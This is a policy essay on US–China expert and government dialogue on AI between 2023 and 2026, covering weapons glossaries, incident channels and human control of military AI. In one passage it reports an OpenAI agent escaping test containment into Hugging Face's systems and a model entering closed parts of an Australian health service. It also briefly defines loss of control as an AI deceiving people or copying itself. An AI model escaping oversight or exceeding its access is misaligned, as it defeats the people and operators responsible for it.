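The Chinese glossary is more permissive on autonomous weapons than the American one. The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it, even if a supervisor can override it. The Chinese glossary follows a government paper that divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without any human control during the whole mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that people can't predict. A ban on weapons with all five features would restrict armies very little, since few commanders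 would want a weapon they can't switch off.

The teams have also spent much of the last two rounds on "loss of control". The Americans use the term to mean that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by the military lawyer Li Qiang, also covers a system that fails to do what people intended, which, taken literally, would include an ordinary malfunction. The two governments would have to agree on which definition to use before promising to warn each other about a loss of control.

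### The papers on military AI

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Melanie Sisson, one of the American participants, proposes a way to decide which dangers to deal with first. Kahl, Xiao and the CISS researcher Sun Chenghao wrote replies. The exchange, which dates from after July 2025, is the fullest published example of how members of the two teams argue with each other.

Sisson divides a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision sets it off, an AI-enabled system acts, the action does harm, and the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems that can also fail. Governments can't prepare for every possible cause, so they need to rank them. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but nobody has a good way to estimate the probability. Sisson's alternatives are to count the scenarios in which a type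 of system could cause a crisis, or to start with the systems closest to deployment. She says she has no grounds for preferring any of the three methods.

In his reply, Kahl explains why agreements would be hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone with AI software may look the same as one without it, and much of this software also has civilian uses. Letting the other side examine the code could expose weaknesses or invite spying. He therefore favours steps that need little verification. The two countries could notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and agree how to communicate when an AI system does something unintended. They could also require a person to authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime.

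Sun agrees that the probabilities cannot be calculated and would start with technologies near deployment, while watching for others that might suddenly catch up. He wants human control to be demonstrable, because in many systems the human only gives formal approval. This is a good objection by a member of the group that wrote the Chinese definition of meaningful human control to reading that definition literally.

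Xiao's reply is mostly political. She describes a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and gives American export controls as a leading example. She sees rebuilding basic trust as the only way forward. Kahl's list requires much less trust, because most of it could begin while the two countries remain rivals. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because Xiao also supports technical exchanges on AI safety and Sun proposes advance notice of deployments.

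### Advanced AI and misuse

At the webinar in January 2025, Hass said that the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in every area. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, did not think the current approach would lead to it. Dong Ting of CISS attributed the difference partly to philosophy and partly to money, since Chinese start-ups need to earn revenue sooner. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about this among themselves. Schneider thought that leaders' beliefs mattered most, because a government convinced that it has AGI may let the system make decisions about war.

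Lu's later essay, one of five in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, treats AGI as a strategic matter for both countries. He argues that the United States concentrates on building ever more capable models, while China spreads AI through its economy and public services. He doesn't rank the two approaches, but writes that the American one may bring breakthroughs sooner and leaves less room to change course if it fails.

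The two teams are closer on misuse by terrorists and criminals. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the subject, drew on the talks in Munich that February. In it Xiao describes cyberattacks and disinformation as near-term risks, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as less likely but far more destructive. She argues that developers should release general abilities freely but restrict models that tests have shown to help with such weapons, rather than simply choose between open and closed models. Sun suggests bringing the most capable models under multilateral export controls and requiring cloud companies to check who is training large models. He considers the American controls mainly a tool of competition, but concedes that they may keep some unidentified users away from powerful AI. An American could easily accept that argument, but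 the two governments would probably disagree about who should be subject to the controls.

Edelman and Xiao presented the dialogue together at a UN conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva in June 2026. In a Brookings podcast recorded there, Edelman said the talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. He named biological weapons and hacking by non-state actors as shared worries. Hass said progress over the seven years had been "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the work suddenly moved ahead. That makes it difficult to judge the dialogue by any single round.

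The other essays in the June 2026 collection are Chinese proposals, without American replies. Sun wants to extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and suggests that unofficial talks work out which ones. But he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Qi Haotian of Peking University explains that control over the final launch decision may not be enough, because AI can influence the warnings and advice leaders receive long before anyone has to decide. He proposes a narrow emergency channel for AI incidents. Officials would exchange a few facts, such as when the problem began, which systems it affected and whether someone might have faked the signals, and leave blame for later.

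Dong writes about fake video and other disinformation, which she says has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries. This seems a little too strong, since Schneider had used AI-enabled disinformation in her scenarios, and Brookings had recommended in 2024 that the governments discuss deepfakes. Dong proposes only that, when a suspicious video appears during a crisis, the two governments consult for a few hours before either responds in public.

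## Whether unofficial talks led to government talks, 2023–2026

In February 2024, three months after Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI, two CISS researchers wrote in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* that unofficial dialogues had laid "an important foundation" for official ones (Sun and Liu, 2024). The only unofficial China–US dialogue they named was their own centre's with Brookings. They therefore have an interest in the claim, though it may still be right. There have been few enough official talks to examine each one.

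### The official talks under Biden

Biden and Xi held a summit in San Francisco in November 2023 and, according to Sun and Liu, agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They seem to have settled little else, since Sun and Liu were still urging the governments to decide on its structure, agenda and negotiators. In January 2024, Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed to hold the first meeting that spring.

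Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and there was no second meeting under Biden. Accounts differ on what the Geneva meeting was about. Xu and Sun (2024) wrote three weeks later, in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, that the emphasis was on the safety of advanced systems. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the meeting focused on military uses and calls it a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

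Geopolitechs describes a less one-sided Chinese side, with the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator in supporting roles. But it too describes the two countries as having different aims. China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

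In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear weapons must remain under human control. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) calls this a clear red line. It was probably the most specific agreement on AI between the two governments during Biden's term, and it came from the presidents rather than a further round of the Geneva talks.

### The talks under Trump

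After Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would pursue cooperation on AI. The two presidents agreed to restart official talks only in May 2026, in Beijing. By July officials were planning a meeting for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters.

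The meeting took place in the United States as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" for AI emergencies, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported on 21 September. The incident line therefore came before the summit, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also notes.

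After the summit, the two governments published almost the same three sentences about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI", but this is only Trump's preferred name for the technology and doesn't limit the talks to machines smarter than people. The Chinese text also puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American one "by November 2026", a small difference that turned out to be awkward.

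China also announced that it and the US would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which of the two channels the governments would use if a military AI system caused an accident.

### November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him giving two versions of the commitment, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and the other that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

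The second version is much weaker because it would allow a drone to find and destroy a single truck with nobody watching, provided a person had ordered the wider operation. "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than either definition of meaningful human control in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries. This is Bessent's account, so Beijing may understand the commitment differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

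It is uncertain whether the planned November round took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the round, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Five days after the summit, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri on what the talks should cover next, and the page still described the next dialogue as set for November.

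The most likely explanation is that the Shenzhen summit was itself the round of talks. In September Bessent had said that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks. About a week before the summit, he said he hoped to use it to discuss warnings about incidents and standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). If so, officials had to divide their time between AI, tariffs, farm exports and Iran.

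Chinese negotiators had apparently expected something more detailed. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that one problem might be agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Another might be setting rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one government fails to report. Neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned such rules in their reported remarks after the summit.

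The incident channel may not be working either. In November, Bessent described it as something the two countries were still establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. A week later, EconoTimes reported that there was still no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. There has been no clear public sign since then that the channel has opened, though governments could open one without announcing it.

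### Evidence for the dialogue's influence

Evidence that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lead to government talks could come from the timing of events, from ideas or wording that appear in both sets of talks, or from officials who say they used the experts' work.

| Official step | Timing | Shared ideas | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold talks, November 2023 | The dialogue was four years old | Fu Ying had called for official talks in 2020 | CISS researchers claim influence but name no official |
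| Geneva meeting, May 2024 | Ninth round three months earlier | General concern about military AI | Hass describes the officials as unprepared |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Eleventh round a month earlier | Human control, a principle in wide use | Not known |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Xiao Qian's article three weeks earlier | Emergency contacts for AI incidents | A Chinese commentator spoke to experts and to a person in the official talks |
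| Shenzhen agreement, November 2026 | Sun Chenghao's article six months earlier | Human control beyond nuclear weapons | Not known |

The timing is only weak evidence that the unofficial talks led to the government talks. The experts have met often since 2019, so almost anything the governments did would have come soon after one of their meetings. The timing does show that the experts began talking before the officials did.

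Shared ideas are only slightly more useful as evidence for 2023 and 2024. Fu's call for official talks was too general for its influence to be traced. Human control is a more specific idea, and the experts had discussed it from the start, but so had diplomats, lawyers and the Red Cross. The United States had also adopted the principle for its own nuclear forces in 2022. Biden could therefore have proposed it without the Tsinghua seminars, though they may have helped Chinese officials see it as something other than an American trap.

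The evidence for September 2026 is better. In *Foreign Policy* on 31 August, Xiao suggested that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI, which could later grow into a crisis channel. She listed what they might report, including unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious cyber incidents involving AI and failures that affect critical infrastructure. Three weeks later, Bessent announced the incident line. Kahl and Qi had already made similar proposals.

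The resemblance is close, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. Officials had been preparing the September meeting since at least July, so Xiao's article probably came too late to give them the idea, though the experts may have passed it on privately months before. The idea may also have passed from officials to the experts. CISS exists partly to serve Chinese foreign policy, and its deputy director may have been publicly presenting an idea Beijing already favoured.

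The governments also left much of the experts' advice unused. Xiao thought misuse by terrorists and criminals was the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and she wanted a joint technical group that met regularly. Neither appears in the September announcement. She also asked both sides to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.

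On military AI, Sun had advised the governments in May to deepen the principles they already shared and not to rush into substantive military talks. Sun proposed extending human control to other strategic systems, but by Bessent's account the two presidents went further and applied it to military decisions in general. Perhaps years of expert discussion had made this seem uncontroversial. The simpler explanation is that a broad, undefined commitment required little of the presidents, and they could make it without experts.

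Testimony would be much stronger evidence of influence than either of these, for instance if an American negotiator said that she had taken the Chinese glossary to Geneva or that a memo from the dialogue had changed her instructions. Sun and Liu offer no such testimony. The closest thing for 2026 is the Yuyuan Tantian commentary, whose author had spoken both to leading participants in China–US track-two talks and to the person on the Chinese negotiating side. The problem it puts first, agreeing on what counts as a serious loss of control, is one that the expert teams had worked on at their last two rounds. This makes it plausible that Chinese negotiators knew of the experts' work, but it doesn't show that they used it.

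### Other explanations

Both leaders had their own reasons to talk about AI. Xiao notes that Xi spent a quarter of his keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026 on safety, calling for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI to remain under human control. Xi pressed for safeguards again at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump had nevertheless issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June. Washington could also want talks for reasons other than mutual understanding. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports former officials' argument that talks on AI safety give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

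The two governments also had other obvious reasons to discuss AI in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year before the San Francisco summit. Earlier in the month of that summit, China and the United States had joined other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain, so they did not need much persuading to discuss the subject with each other.

By 2026 accidents had also become a reason for government talks. In Xiao's account, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. EconoTimes describes another case in June, in which an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint before the September talks, said that both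 sides wanted to be sure they could manage a crisis that crossed borders, and that the Chinese were worried about weak American regulation. Such accidents are probably the best explanation for the incident channel, because they show the need for one more clearly than a policy paper can.

Even if unofficial experts did help, Brookings and CISS would share the credit with other groups. Xiao mentions the International Dialogues on AI Safety and a growing number of track-two talks. The track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026 was also well placed to influence the September exchange, because it took place only weeks earlier and Chinese government agencies attended.

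These explanations are compatible. An accident can prompt an official to look for a proposal, and experts may have written that proposal two years earlier. But the accidents and the leaders' own interests could have led to official talks without the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, while it is hard to imagine the dialogue doing so alone.

### The sceptics and the Geneva test

Hass has often heard, both in government and since leaving it, that track-two talks achieve little. The sceptics have a reasonable case, since participants can't commit anyone to anything and most people who give up a week to attend already believe in talking. Some of the organisers' own writing supports the sceptics. Xiao says the main obstacles are "less technical than political", and if so, more discussion among experts will not remove them. Xu and Sun complained in 2024 that track-two talks on AI involved mostly foreign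 policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry.

Edelman answered the sceptics in the Brookings podcast of July 2026. He said experts outside government can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability", leaving officials free to take up an idea or walk away from it. He compared this to a UN group of experts on cybersecurity he had belonged to. He also said officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for that work. He said track two may have better ideas than diplomats, but did not claim it has better access.

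This is a good answer to the charge that talks without authority are pointless, but it is less help in judging whether these particular talks changed anything. If a government can deny that it took an idea from the experts, outsiders can't tell whether it took one. The UN comparison also makes track two look more influential than it is, because governments nominate the experts in the UN group and so have some reason to read what they write.

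The Geneva meeting is the closest thing to a test of whether the unofficial dialogue helped government talks, and the result reflects poorly on the dialogue. Hass called the meeting, the Biden administration's one attempt at official talks, "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held nine rounds of talks over more than four years. A government willing to listen should be able to learn from such talks what the other side wants to discuss and why.

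Perhaps the officials never received the experts' findings, or received them and went ahead with their own plans. In either case, Sun and Liu's "foundation" did little to help the first government talks. A defender of the dialogue could fairly say that agreeing an agenda is a job for diplomats, and that Hass was blaming the diplomats. But this defence reduces the claim considerably, to saying that track two can supply ideas and acquaintances that officials can still waste. Geneva might also have gone even worse without the earlier talks, although nobody can check this.

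Hass advised aligning the two agendas before the renewed talks began. He also predicted in the podcast that the presidents would want some progress to show between their meetings in May and September. The incident line fits that prediction well and suggests that the summit calendar contributed at least as much as the experts to the result.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, gave a further reason to put official talks first. At an October 2026 event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said that Beijing's official support "matters a lot", even if the dialogue is limited at first, because it amounts to a "green light from the top". He thought the two sides could begin with "selective sharing", perhaps discussing incidents that were already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. He hoped the November meeting would make the talks regular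 and give the two sides a way to communicate about cross-border incidents.

Chan's point about governments also applies to Chinese experts. A clear signal from Xi that the subject is welcome should reduce the risks Xiao sees for researchers who join technical discussions, at least on the Chinese side. The official talks may therefore help the unofficial ones more than the reverse.
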